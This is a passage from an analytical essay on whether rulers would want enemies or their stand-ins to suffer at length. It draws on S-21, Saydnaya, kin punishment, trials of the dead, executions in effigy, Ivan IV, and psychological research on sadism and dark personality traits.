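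The work of S-21 centered on extracting written confessions. In *Voices from S-21* (1999), the historian David Chandler draws on notebooks in which interrogators recorded their training. Their instructors told them to try political pressure before torture, to hurt prisoners for answers and not for fun, and to avoid killing anyone who had not finished confessing. Medics treated the injured so that questioning could continue. A confession could run to hundreds of pages, and a prisoner might confess to serving the CIA, the KGB and Vietnam.

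The confessions from S-21 were nearly worthless as intelligence. The leaders read and circulated them but held no show trials. Chandler suggests that they wanted the material for a secret history of the party that blamed every failure on treason. Much of the torture there thus had no real use, though the leaders believed it did. Since premise 1 is about what rulers want, that belief still counts against it.

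Prisoners were of no further interest once their files were complete. Guards drove them at night to Choeung Ek, outside the city, struck them on the neck with an iron bar and cut their throats, which saved ammunition. When the purges of 1978 brought in more people than the staff could question, guards killed many without interrogating them. The regime probably did not seek pain for its own sake, since it skipped torture when time was short.

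A few practices that look like surplus cruelty had a practical purpose. Interrogators humiliated prisoners to break them, for example by making them bow to a picture of a dog with the head of Ho Chi Minh, the Vietnamese leader. Medics drained some prisoners of so much blood that they died, and the blood went to hospitals. Individual guards were sadistic on their own initiative, but historians have found no sign that Pol Pot visited the prison or asked for anyone to suffer longer than it took to get a confession.

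### Saydnaya under the Assads

Saydnaya is a military prison north of Damascus that opened in 1987 under Hafez al-Assad. It became notorious under his son Bashar after the uprising of 2011. For *Human Slaughterhouse* (2017), Amnesty International interviewed 84 people, including former prisoners, guards and judges. It estimated that the authorities had hanged between 5,000 and 13,000 people there, at night and in groups of up to 50, from September 2011 to December 2015. A military field court had spent between one and three minutes on each case. The defence minister or the army's chief of staff signed the death sentences on the president's behalf. In 2022 an association of former prisoners estimated that more than 30,000 people had died there by 2018, including those who died of torture, hunger and untreated illness.

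Most of these prisoners had already confessed in the cells of the intelligence services, so torture at Saydnaya did little for interrogators. Guards beat prisoners on arrival, forbade them to speak or to look at a guard, and withheld food, water and medicine. On nights when they hanged prisoners, guards told the chosen men that they were moving to a civilian prison, then took them to a cellar and beat them for hours before the hanging, though nobody wanted any more information from them.

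This is the clearest case of useless pain in the four regimes, but the killing that followed is hard to reconcile with orders to make the men suffer as long as possible. A former judge told Amnesty that some of the younger prisoners were too light for the rope to kill them, and that officers' assistants pulled them down to break their necks. It seems more likely that the guards were free to do as they liked with prisoners whose treatment no longer mattered to the state, and that the staff still had to finish the executions that night.

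Deterrence may explain part of it. The regime denied the hangings, but it released some prisoners and allowed some families short visits. Syrians therefore knew enough to fear the prison, which was useful to Assad whether or not he planned it.

When rebels took Damascus in December 2024, they opened the prison, and investigators gained access to sites and files they had studied from abroad for years. Crowds came looking for relatives and for rumoured underground floors full of prisoners. The White Helmets, a rescue organisation, searched and found no hidden cells. Many documents disappeared in the confusion. The UN commission of inquiry on Syria concluded in *Web of Agony* (2025) that torture under the former government was systematic and amounted to crimes against humanity. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the regime had spent about two years secretly moving thousands of bodies from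 a mass grave at Qutayfah to a site in the desert. In December the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists described a cache of military police photographs showing more than 10,000 people who had died in custody between 2015 and 2024.

The photographs show that people kept dying in custody beyond the desperate first years of the war, even after 2018, when Assad had retaken most of the country and seemed safe. Each body was numbered and photographed, which shows how bureaucratic the system was. The evidence links Assad to the system through the chain of command, but it does not include an order from him for any prisoner to suffer more, or longer, than the system already provided for.

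### How the cases fare on the four tests

| Case | Did the regime punish in secret? | Did it go on without a threat? | Did it need victims to know why? | Was a quick death enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Terror | Yes, for most killings | Most victims posed none, but Stalin feared spies and war | No; many died after a hearing on paper only | Yes |
| 20 July plotters | Partly; the trials were half-public and insiders saw the film | Killings went on after they could change nothing | Somewhat; a judge screamed at the accused in court | Probably not for the first eight; yes for Rommel |
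| S-21 | Yes, almost completely | Leaders went on believing in hidden traitors | No; prisoners had to invent their own offences | Yes, once the confession was complete |
| Saydnaya | The hangings, yes; the prison's reputation, no | Yes, after 2018, though some rebels held out | No; guards hid the sentence until the last minutes | Yes for the executioners, but guards beat the men first |

The secrecy test separates these motives imperfectly, because a regime that simply wants people gone, whether or not they suffer, can also pass it. A regime that wants to remove half a million people has good reason to do it quietly, since the next victims will not run or resist if they don't know what is coming. Removal is the best explanation of most of the deaths in the Great Terror. This motive passes the tests of secrecy and ignorance, and is ruled out only by asking whether a quick death would be enough,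 as it was for Stalin's executioners and Duch's in thousands of cases.

The column on whether victims knew why they were punished fits poorly with revenge as a motive. Aristotle's avenger wants his victim to know who is punishing him and why, and only the plotters' trial comes close to that. Roland Freisler, the presiding judge, shouted at the defendants and tried to stop them from explaining themselves. Even so, the regime did not insist that the plotters understand their punishment. In April 1945 an SS officer took only a few minutes to try Hans von Dohnanyi, a lawyer in the resistance, who was half-conscious on a stretcher and can have understood little of it.

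### The selection problem

These four regimes are among the most studied in history because they were among the worst, so they don't represent how rulers usually treat their enemies. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz count 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, but writers on cruelty focus on a handful of them. Most of the others jailed, exiled, shot or bought off their opponents, and few people outside those countries remember the details.

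The same distortion occurs within a single regime. Germany's justice ministry recorded 5,764 executions in 1944. Even if all the killings connected with 20 July had happened that year, they would make up about 3 percent of that figure, and the reports of deliberately slow deaths concern the first group of eight. A night in September 1943 was far more typical of Plötzensee. After an air raid damaged the prison, the staff hanged 186 prisoners to keep them from escaping, and no one filmed the hangings for headquarters.

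Stories about famous cases also become distorted. Those about piano wire, secret floors under Saydnaya and Hitler in the cinema all spread because they fit what people already believed about the regimes. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge a similar problem, that historians and journalists may see more malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did more good. Their example of Mao Zedong taking pleasure in watching torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, whose handling of sources many historians of China have criticised. The story may be true, but colourful stories like this need better sources than plainer ones do.

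The records are also biased in the other direction, because cruelty that a ruler kept secret from everyone, which would be the best evidence for premise 1, is the least likely to be archived. Foreign armies overran Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, and Assad fled overnight, so all three left papers that a regime with more time would have burned. Nobody knows how many private prisons left no records. This is a reason to be somewhat less confident in the low end of the estimate, but missing records aren't evidence that such prisons existed.

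### What the record supports

A weak form of premise 1 is probably true. Hitler very likely wanted the men of 20 July to die badly. He denied them a soldier's death by shooting and had cameras put in the execution room, and neither step made the regime safer. The evidence that he went further, by watching the footage repeatedly or giving a precise instruction for slow strangling, is much weaker than commonly believed.

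Building a punishment simulation would require a stronger wish, to keep an enemy in pain for a long time rather than kill him. None of the four rulers clearly showed this wish. Stalin, Hitler and Pol Pot could have kept hated rivals in cells for years, but they generally had them killed within hours or weeks of a confession or sentence. When jailers kept someone alive for more torture, as they did with Schlabrendorff and the prisoners of S-21, they wanted information or a confession.

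That preference for killing may have been partly due to circumstances. A living rival could escape or become the figurehead of the next coup, and Hitler in August 1944 was losing a war. Rulers who faced no such danger might have kept their rivals alive longer. Saydnaya raises the separate worry that prolonged suffering may not require a ruler who wants it. Guards there inflicted pain with no purpose, and the government did not mind. The suffering lasted for years, but there is no evidence that the ruler wished for it.

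## Punishing families, the dead and the absent

A punishment simulation would usually hurt a mind that had done nothing wrong. A stand-in commits no offence before its makers switch it on, and even an exact copy probably does not inherit the original's guilt. A ruler who ordered one would have to be willing to punish somebody other than the offender. Many rulers have been willing, and have imprisoned their enemies' wives, children and grandchildren, put corpses on trial or hanged portraits of people who had escaped. Most of these practices had uses that a hidden simulation would not have, such as seizing an estate or silencing a critic.

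### Wives and children of "enemies of the people"

Kin punishment means punishing people for an offence attributed to a relative. The Soviet government made it law in June 1934 for the families of soldiers who had fled abroad. Ilic (2006), in *The Forgotten Five Per Cent*, reports that relatives who stayed behind faced five to ten years in a labour camp or five years' exile in Siberia. Stalin said publicly in 1935 that a son does not answer for his father. But according to the diary of Georgi Dimitrov, who led the Communist International, Stalin proposed a toast in November 1937 to the destruction of all enemies and their kin.

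The main operation against families had begun that August, when Yezhov signed NKVD Order No. 00486. It told officials to arrest the wives of men whom military courts had convicted as traitors or as members of "Right-Trotskyist" spy and sabotage organisations, whether or not the couples had formally married. Officials could also arrest a divorced wife if she had been connected with her former husband's supposed crimes, had helped him to evade arrest, or had known what he was doing and kept quiet. The sentence was five to eight years in a camp. Wives who had denounced their husbands were exempt. Women who were pregnant, nursing, seriously ill or old could stay at home under observation, but for many this only postponed the arrest.

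Babies went to the camps with their mothers and moved to a nursery or children's home at twelve to eighteen months. Older children went to state homes unless a relative not under suspicion took them in. The NKVD could send those over 15 to a camp or labour colony if it judged them "socially dangerous". In December 1937 officials in Kiev reported taking 4,151 children from the wives of men arrested in operations against Poles, Germans and other groups.

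Estimates of the number of wives punished differ. According to an October 1938 memorandum to Stalin, more than 18,000 had been arrested under the order. The Dmitriev Affair gives totals of almost 40,000 wives convicted and about 20,000 children placed in orphanages. Few of the wives were shot. Ilic estimates that women made up about 4 or 5 percent of the people executed in the Great Terror. She thinks many of these women were not victims of the order, since the regional lists contain so many nuns, single women and members of banned parties.

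Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the government at the time, defended the arrests half a century later by saying that the families had to be isolated so they could not spread complaints. He may have been justifying himself, but the way the NKVD ran the operation fits his explanation. In November 1937, with prisons and orphanages overcrowded, Yezhov had the wives of men caught in the operations against national minorities exiled instead of sent to camps. A second order in October 1938 limited arrests to wives who had taken part in their husbands' activities or whose own opinions were suspect, and it told officers to recruit other wives as informers. The far larger operation against former kulaks mostly spared relatives from arrest. The regime feared peasants' widows less than the widows of generals and party leaders, who had connections.

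None of this suggests that Stalin wanted the women's suffering for its own sake. The historian Robert Conquest described the special camp for wives at Potma as having strict discipline but comparatively mild living conditions. The order was secret, so deterrence was probably a lesser aim, although neighbours could see who had disappeared.

Stalin's treatment of his own staff looks more personal. He had the wives of several men arrested while the men kept working for him, among them the wife of Mikhail Kalinin, the head of state. When his secretary, Alexander Poskrebyshev, protested at the arrest of his wife Bronislava, Stalin offered to find him another wife. Bronislava was shot, and Poskrebyshev kept his post until 1953. The remark may have been sadistic teasing, but it was also an effective test of loyalty, because a man who kept working for Stalin after that would probably put up with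 anything. In either case, Stalin's target was the husband, who had to know what was happening.

### Sippenhaft after July 1944

The Nazis called kin punishment *Sippenhaft*, or family liability. Five days after the bomb attack on Hitler of 20 July 1944, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told army officers that a traitor had bad blood and that his family would be punished with him. He presented this as ancient Germanic law and told the officers not to call it Bolshevik, so he evidently expected them to think it was.

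Loeffel (2007) found in *Sippenhaft, Terror and Fear in Nazi Germany* that the regime arrested about 180 relatives of the conspirators, including grandparents, parents-in-law and babies a few weeks old. Up to 44 children lived in a special camp at Bad Sachsa, where the staff gave them new names and generally separated them from their siblings. The regime may have planned to have them adopted.

The arrests were patchy from the beginning, and they soon stopped. The Gestapo left alone the families of Helmuth von Moltke, Wilhelm Canaris and Hans Oster, three important figures in the resistance. In late August Himmler assigned an SS officer to pay maintenance to the families of executed men. By the end of October most of the wives were free and only 18 children remained at Bad Sachsa. The Gestapo even returned a confiscated house to the widow of General Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, after she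 argued that half the couple's property was hers under a prenuptial agreement.

The threats continued long after the arrests had slowed. From August 1944 until March 1945, generals, the High Command and finally Hitler warned soldiers that their families would be punished if they deserted or committed treason. Loeffel cites a study of 3,001 military court cases, of which only 35 (1.2 percent) possibly involved Sippenhaft. Many of the 35 involved soldiers from annexed territories such as Alsace and Luxembourg, whose families the regime treated more harshly.

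Rumours exaggerated what the regime did to families. When American troops captured Aachen in October 1944, the German commander, Colonel Gerhard Wilck, at first refused to sign a document containing the words "unconditional surrender". He told his interrogators that he feared for his family and was certain the regime had executed the family of Field Marshal von Witzleben. Loeffel found no sign that it had even arrested them. In December the head of the security police, Ernst Kaltenbrunner, circulated a memorandum to counter "bloodthirsty fantasies" about the killing of children and old women. A regime that cared only about fear would have let the stories spread. Loeffel suggests that the leaders found the arrest of German women and children unpalatable, and that well-connected Nazis kept writing to Himmler to get their own relatives out, though he admits this explanation is hard to prove.

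The families of captured officers who had formed the League of German Officers in the Soviet Union fared worse. The League called on the army to turn against Hitler, and the regime arrested almost 50 of the officers' relatives. Most stayed in concentration camps until Allied troops freed them. Hitler could not reach the officers themselves, so he could punish only their families. By the end of the year the League had more than 4,000 members. Someone bent on revenge would have punished the families of those who joined later too, but Hitler apparently left them alone.

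Local officials were sometimes more spiteful than the policy required. A party boss in Bayreuth pressed for action against Stauffenberg's 85-year-old great-uncle, with no evidence against him, and he died in solitary confinement. A Hitler Youth leader stripped a ten-year-old boy of his badges in front of the other boys and told them that this was what a traitor's son looked like.

### Three generations in North Korea

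North Korea has gone furthest in treating guilt as hereditary. Its founder, Kim Il-sung, reportedly told his security officials that the "seed" of class enemies and factionalists "must be eliminated through three generations". In 2014, the UN Commission of Inquiry on North Korea found that camp guards learned this doctrine in basic training and that several camps displayed it on large boards. A former guard dated the instruction to 1958, while other sources date it to 1972.

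When the state purged someone, it often sent that person's parents, spouse, siblings and children to a political prison camp. A spouse could sometimes avoid the camp by accepting an immediate divorce. Daughters who had already married usually stayed free, because officials counted them as members of their husbands' families. This exemption suggests that the aim was to extinguish hostile family lines, since a ruler who wanted to torment an offender through the people he loved would have no reason to spare his married daughters.

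The Database Center for North Korean Human Rights, a South Korean organisation, examined why 832 inmates had been imprisoned and found that 35.7 percent were held only because of a relative's supposed offence. The data come from people who escaped North Korea and are not a random sample, but they suggest that people were routinely imprisoned for family guilt. Most camps held people for life, and inmates faced hunger, forced labour and the threat of execution.

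Kim Hye-sook was 13 when agents arrested her on her way home from school and took her to a camp where her family was already living. She spent 28 years there. Guards warned inmates that they would be executed if they asked why they were there. Her father challenged the guards about it, and the family never saw him again. A relative told her only after her release that her grandfather had fled to the South during the Korean War.

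This case comes closer to punishing a stand-in than anything the Soviet or Nazi governments did to families. The state could not reach the grandfather, who may never have learned what happened, so it made his descendants suffer for decades in his place. It plainly did not need them to understand the punishment. But the commission says the camps were meant to remove whole groups from society, prevent any challenge to the leader and warn everyone else, rather than to cause suffering for its own sake. In its view, family guilt was particularly effective against dissent because anyone who opposed the government had to be prepared to sacrifice close relatives too. The state also used the prisoners for labour. Hunger in the camps was deliberate, and the commission describes it as a means of control and punishment, so the authorities were more than indifferent to these families' suffering, but they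 did have uses for it.

North Korea's practice of punishing families for a relative's alleged crimes may be in decline. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025) says that at least four political prison camps still operate and that the state still sends families to them. It also says that officials have reportedly applied guilt by association less rigorously in recent years, and that some children and grandchildren of accused people have been released. Information about the camps is very limited, so the improvement is uncertain.

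### Relatives of exiles today

When a critic is abroad and beyond arrest, a government can arrest the critic's family at home. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* calls this "coercion by proxy". In an extreme case, North Korea executed Kim Eun-chol's brother after Kim escaped to the South and began speaking publicly about his three years in a camp. Kim's sister then killed herself.

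Hong Kong applies this pressure through the law. Anna Kwok runs the Hong Kong Democracy Council, a campaign group in Washington. In 2023 the authorities offered 1 million Hong Kong dollars (about $128,000) for information leading to her arrest, and they later banned anyone from handling money for her, according to WBHM's *Father of US-based Hong Kong activist convicted under national security law*. Police arrested her father, Kwok Yin-sang, in April 2025 after he tried to cash in an insurance policy in her name worth about $11,000. He was the first person in the city charged with this offence, and in February 2026 a court sentenced the 69-year-old to eight months in prison, according to The Star's *Father of Hong Kong activist sentenced to eight months in jail* (2026).

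Chow, in *Hong Kong fugitive’s father jailed for trying to cash out her insurance*, reports that the court rejected the suggestion of collective punishment. Kwok was formally convicted of something he had done himself, but the act was an offence only because of who his daughter is. Amnesty International's *Hong Kong* (2026) says he was the first relative of a wanted overseas activist to be convicted under the city's security laws, and calls the conviction a precedent meant to terrify others into silence.

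Governments also punish the relatives of critics who have not left the country. In mid-November 2026 Iranian security forces raided the home of Sepideh Gholian, a journalist and labour rights campaigner, in the southern city of Dezful. Front Line Defenders' *Sepideh Gholian at imminent risk of imprisonment* reports that they beat and detained her father and her 17-year-old niece, and detained her brother soon afterwards. The organisation regards the arrests as a reprisal against her.

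Nobody has a good count of such cases. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, recorded 126 incidents in 2025 in which governments acted against critics abroad, and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments have been responsible. These totals cover only direct physical acts such as detention, deportation and assault, not threats to relatives at home. New Eurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’* explains that threats to friends and family are harder to track and confirm. Many families presumably say nothing for fear of making things worse. The Human Rights Defenders blog (2026) describes 66 reprisal cases from 24 countries that a Geneva organisation submitted to the UN in May 2026. Some involved attacks on relatives, but the blog gives no separate figure for them.

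Coercion of this kind works only if the exile finds out. If Hong Kong had jailed Kwok's father in secret and told his daughter he was well, she would have had no reason to stop campaigning. The relative is useful to the regime because somebody outside the prison loves him. A simulated relative might also serve as a hostage, but only if the exile knew about it.

### Corpses on trial

General Friedrich Olbricht was one of the four officers shot on the night of 20 July 1944. After Olbricht's wife was arrested, the military commander in Dresden decided to have the couple's son's body dug up from the local military cemetery. The son had died fighting in Russia in 1941. Loeffel calls this a symbolic sort of Sippenhaft, and it is hard to see what other purpose it could have had.

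People have long punished the dead. In the best-known case, in January 897, Pope Stephen VI put his predecessor Formosus, who had died the previous April, on trial before a church council in Rome. Attendants dressed the decaying body in papal robes and sat it on a throne. Stephen accused it, and a deacon answered on its behalf. The council found Formosus guilty of perjury and of having moved unlawfully from another bishopric to Rome. Stephen's men cut off the three fingers with which Formosus had given blessings, and the body ended up in the Tiber. Liutprand of Cremona, who wrote the most vivid account some sixty years later, blamed the wrong pope, so his details may be unreliable, but writers closer to the event confirm that the trial took place.

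The verdict cancelled everything Formosus had done as pope, including his ordinations of clergy. This may have helped Stephen, whom Formosus had made a bishop. Church law forbade bishops to move to another city, and Formosus was charged with doing so. If Stephen's own appointment had never been valid, he had not broken this rule by becoming bishop of Rome. Stephen's political allies also hated Formosus for crowning a rival emperor. Hatred no doubt played a part in the trial, but its purpose was to degrade the corpse in public and strip it of its office, and nobody thought the corpse could feel pain. A council in 898 annulled the verdict and banned trials of the dead.

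The English Parliament took revenge on Oliver Cromwell in January 1661, more than two years after he died. Officials dug up his body and those of Henry Ireton and John Bradshaw, who had helped bring about the execution of Charles I. On the anniversary of the king's death, hangmen hanged the three bodies at Tyburn, took them down at sunset and beheaded them. The heads were put on poles above Westminster Hall. Parliament also declared the dead men's estates forfeit. Samuel Pepys, who had held a minor post under Cromwell's government and now worked for the king's navy, wrote in his diary that it troubled him to see so brave a man dishonoured, though he might otherwise deserve it. Pepys saw the punishment as a matter of honour, and the choice of date suggests that Parliament did too. If Parliament had wanted to cause pain, it could have hurt living men, and it had already had ten people executed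 for the king's death the previous October.

Money was often the main reason to convict a dead person. In Scotland, the Earl of Gowrie and his brother died in August 1600 during what James VI described as an attempt on the king's life. Parliament tried them for treason that November with their bodies in the room. A conviction allowed the Crown to take lands that would otherwise have passed to the earl's heirs. The French criminal ordinance of 1670 set out a procedure for trying a corpse, or the dead person's memory if the body was gone. It applied to treason, duelling and suicide, among other offences, and the court appointed a guardian to speak for the accused.

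### Portraits on the gallows

French courts also sentenced fugitives in their absence. Under the ordinance of 1670, when a court condemned a fugitive to death, the executioner hung a picture of that person in a public square. For lesser sentences, a written notice was enough. If the fugitive then surrendered or was caught, the judgment lapsed and the trial began again. Having been hanged in a picture did not reduce any later sentence, which shows how little it counted as a penalty. The display announced the sentence, disgraced the fugitive, and helped prepare for the seizure of property.

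Florence had done something similar in 1478, after conspirators murdered Giuliano de' Medici in the cathedral. The city paid Sandro Botticelli to paint a government building's wall with portraits of the traitors hanging. One of them, Bernardo Bandini, had escaped to Constantinople, and the verse beneath his portrait called him a rebel awaiting a crueller death. The Florentines still wanted to execute Bandini himself, and they hanged him the following year after the Ottoman sultan handed him over.

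The Spanish Inquisition burned effigies of heretics who had fled or died, and sometimes burned the bones of the dead as well. The historians Jaime Contreras and Gustav Henningsen counted 826 people burned in person and 778 burned in effigy between 1540 and 1700 in the trial summaries they studied. The Inquisition also confiscated the property of those it condemned and barred their descendants from many offices, so a verdict against a grandfather could ruin a living family. Francisco Peña, a church lawyer who edited the standard manual for inquisitors in 1578, wrote that the main purpose of a trial and execution was to serve the public good and frighten others, not to save the soul of the accused.

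People who burned an effigy knew it felt nothing. Execution in effigy is therefore good evidence that rulers and crowds want to see an enemy symbolically destroyed, but not that they want a substitute to suffer. If anything, it counts against premise 4, the claim that a ruler's wish for suffering would extend to simulated people, because a court content with straw and paint would presumably be content with a video. The people who did hope to cause pain through an image melted wax figures or stuck pins in them, and they expected the enemy to feel it.

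### Ivan the Terrible and the souls of his victims

Jailers who punish an offender's relative know that they are hurting somebody else, and the offender's corpse cannot suffer. Tsar Ivan IV of Russia may have wanted to make the offender himself suffer after death.

Between 1565 and 1572 Ivan's *oprichniki*, a corps of guards who answered only to him, killed thousands of nobles, servants and townspeople. They drowned some, hacked others to pieces, and left bodies to dogs or forbade anyone to bury them. The Russian historian A. A. Bulychev argued in *Between Saints and Demons* (2005) that these methods had a religious purpose. Orthodox Christians dreaded a sudden death without confession. They believed that a proper burial and the prayers of the living helped a soul, and in popular belief people who died violently and lay unburied could find no rest. A man whom the guards killed without warning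 and fed to dogs lost these protections, and if they killed his family too, nobody was left to pray for him. Another Russian historian, Andrei Yurganov, had argued in 1997 that Ivan believed the Last Judgement was near and saw himself as carrying out God's punishment of sinners in advance.

Ivan's behaviour at the end of his life fits this reading. In 1582 and 1583, after the death of the son he is usually thought to have struck in a rage, he sent monasteries lists of people he had put to death, along with money for prayers. The lists account for more than 3,000 victims. Where the clerks had no names, they wrote that God knew them. Ivan evidently believed that prayer could still affect his victims' souls.

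That belief does not prove that he set out to damn them. No surviving order states such an aim, and many of the details come from foreigners and from enemies who had reasons to make him look monstrous. Drowning was also a quick way to kill many people, and bodies left in the street frightened those who saw them. In 1564 Ivan wrote to Prince Andrei Kurbsky, a commander who had defected to Lithuania, and asked why, if Kurbsky was so righteous, he had not accepted death at his tsar's hands and earned eternal life. If Ivan believed this, he could not have been sure that killing a man would send him to hell. The American historian Edward Keenan argued that the letters were a later forgery, but most specialists accept them.

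Bulychev's argument is plausible but unproven. If it is right, Ivan wanted his enemies to suffer where no one could watch and for longer than a human body could last. The evidence does not clearly show that wish in Stalin or Hitler. But Ivan aimed at the victim's own soul, which he had no doubt was the same person. Unlike Ivan, a ruler who ordered a punishment simulation would have to believe that a mind made by engineers was the enemy, or could suffer on the enemy's behalf.

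## Sadism and other dark traits in the public and in rulers

Historians can only infer what Ivan or Stalin felt from what they wrote and ordered. Psychologists have tried to measure the wish to hurt people more directly, by surveying tens of thousands of people, giving students small chances to be cruel, and having experts fill in personality questionnaires about dictators. The research on ordinary people supports part of premise 1, because it shows that some people enjoy another's pain and will give something up to cause it. The research on rulers is much weaker, mainly because it relies on experts' answers about dictators instead of the dictators' own.

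### The dark tetrad and D

The dark tetrad consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, feel entitled to special treatment and need admiration. Machiavellians believe that other people are easy to exploit and deserve it, and they plan accordingly. Psychopathy covers callousness (little empathy or guilt) and impulsive, reckless behaviour, which often occur together. All four traits are matters of degree, and a label like "psychopath" applies to people above a cut-off that researchers choose.

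Sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, is the only one of the four traits that necessarily includes a wish for somebody to suffer. A ruler could be extremely narcissistic, Machiavellian and callous and still have no use for a punishment simulation. Such a ruler might have prisoners tortured to get names and then killed, as happened at S-21, and feel nothing about it. High scores on the other three traits are therefore weak evidence for premise 1.

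They are still some evidence, because people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) developed questionnaires to measure the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, a single tendency that they think underlies all of these traits. They modelled D on g, the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. *Age & Gender Differences in Socially Aversive Personality Traits* describes each dark trait as a "flavored" version of D with some features of its own.

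A person high in D pursues their own interests ruthlessly, even when this harms others and sometimes in order to harm them, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. With such beliefs, a ruler high in D need not think of himself as cruel, and may sincerely hold moral convictions. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of Hitler, who tried to put his dinner guests off meat by describing the slaughter of animals in gruesome detail.

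D does not capture everything about each trait. A person can be far more unusual in sadism than in D, so a study that measures only D, or only the other three traits, could miss the kind of ruler premise 1 describes.

### How psychologists measure dark traits

Most research on dark traits relies on self-report questionnaires. A common one is the 28-item Short Dark Tetrad. The questionnaire for D comes in several lengths, including 16 and 70 items. Respondents mark how far they agree with statements such as "It is hard for me to see someone suffering", and researchers average the answers.

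The questionnaires have technical weaknesses. Dulović, Smyth and Waldeck tested the Short Dark Tetrad on 7,045 people in 12 samples from 11 countries, and found that a five-trait model fitted the answers better than the intended four-trait one. Researchers also know little about whether a given score means the same thing in different cultures, according to *Measurement Invariance of the Short Dark Tetrad Across Cultures and Genders*. That uncertainty is a serious problem for comparisons between a North Korean ruler and an American average.

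A more basic problem is that people can lie. An intelligent person who wanted a powerful job could easily guess which answers to avoid, and no existing test prevents this. Researchers can instead ask people who know the person, but their answers often differ from the person's own. *What is malevolence?* describes a study of 91 leaders of organisations in Germany and Hungary, in which the leaders' own psychopathy scores correlated at only 0.26 with the scores their subordinates gave them. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.) In another study, of 259 heterosexual couples who had been together for about six years on average, the men's ratings of how manipulative they were correlated at 0.32 with their partners' ratings of them. Either the men were hiding something from the researchers or from their partners, or the men and their partners were judging different things.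 If people who live together agree so little, ratings of a dictator by someone who has read about him deserve a good deal of caution.

### Laboratory studies of sadism

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers observe what people do. In 2013 the psychologists Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published two experiments that established sadism as a subject for laboratory research. In one, they told between 70 and 80 students that the study was about tolerance for unpleasant jobs, and let each choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The grinder made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

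Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill the bugs, and about as many chose to help kill them. The killers had the highest average sadism scores. Among the students who scored high in sadism, those who had used the grinder reported more pleasure than those who had picked another job.

In the second experiment, students played a computer game against an opponent in another room and could blast them with loud noise. The opponent never retaliated. When blasting was easy, students high in several of the dark traits did it. The experimenters made some students earn each blast by completing a dull letter-counting task. Of the dark traits, only sadism predicted who would do the extra work. This is the most useful result for premise 1, because it separates people who don't mind hurting someone from people who will work to do it.

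David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian followed this up in 2019 with eight studies totalling 2,255 people, mostly students. People higher in sadism were more aggressive towards both those who had provoked them and those who had done nothing, even after the researchers controlled for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and the other dark traits. They also felt more pleasure while being aggressive, and this pleasure accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression. The pleasure depended on whether they perceived that the target had suffered.

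Participants in the sadism experiments enjoyed themselves because they believed the suffering was real, but the experiments do not show that sadists need a real victim. Nobody in Buckels's laboratory killed a bug, and in noise-blast experiments the opponent usually doesn't exist. A sadistic ruler would therefore want to be convinced that a digital mind was in pain, and engineers might satisfy him by faking the evidence, without hurting anyone.

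Chester and his colleagues also found that people high in sadism felt worse after the aggression. This might put a ruler off, or he might try again in search of the pleasure. Some psychologists have suggested that sadistic behaviour can become addictive, but apparently nobody has tested the idea directly.

Cruelty depends on circumstances as well as character. In 2021 Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues reported nine studies linking sadism with boredom. Some participants watched a very dull video, which made them more willing to put live maggots through what they thought was a shredder. Boredom led only people already high in sadism to behave cruelly when they had other things to do, but it had some effect even on people low in sadism when they had no alternative.

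All these experiments involve small harms over a few minutes, and the participants could assume that a university would not let anything terrible happen. They show that some people do enjoy a stranger's discomfort and that this tendency can be measured, but not how many of the students who ground up bugs would enjoy hearing a person scream. Presumably far fewer still would want it to go on for years.

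### How many people want someone to suffer

The largest public dataset on D includes answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Respondents rated 16 statements, including one that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant joining them in hell. This is close to the wish that premise 1 attributes to rulers. *What is malevolence?* reports that 10.3 percent agreed and another 6.4 percent strongly agreed, about one person in six in total.

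That startling number needs several qualifications. It comes from one statement on a scale, and researchers design such scales to be scored as a whole. Some respondents, perhaps 4 percent, were not answering seriously, although *What is malevolence?* argues that people have more reason to hide such a wish than to invent it. The percentages are not weighted to make each country's sample resemble its population. Atheists can also agree to go to hell without expecting to suffer for it.

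The wording doesn't separate sadism from revenge either. A woman thinking of the man who murdered her daughter could strongly agree without enjoying anybody else's pain. Answers to another statement suggest that many respondents had something like this in mind. Only 11.8 percent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at least one respondent in twenty wanted to make some people suffer but didn't deny that it would be uncomfortable.

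About 21 percent of survey respondents said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. In 2021, around 12 percent of people in a long-running German household survey agreed to some extent that they take revenge for a serious wrong. In another survey, sadism correlated weakly with wanting hell to be created (a rank correlation of 0.25).

If heads of government resembled the people in the D dataset, about 30 of them would agree that they would like to make some people suffer. Almost everyone who agrees with such a statement does nothing about it, and we don't know how many would act on it if that were safe and easy. But the survey suggests that a ruler could want this without being the kind of person who appears once in a century.

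### Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il

The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and his colleagues at the University of Colorado have come closest to measuring sadism in dictators. They used a 225-item questionnaire that Coolidge helped develop, in the version that one person fills out about another. It covers 14 personality disorders, including sadistic personality disorder, a diagnosis that American psychiatrists proposed in the 1980s and later dropped.

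The results are given as T scores, which set the comparison group's average at 50 and its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, at 10 on every scale. The questionnaire's manual treats a score of 70, two standard deviations above average, as a possible sign of a disorder. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of people score 70 or higher, and about one in a thousand scores 81 or higher.

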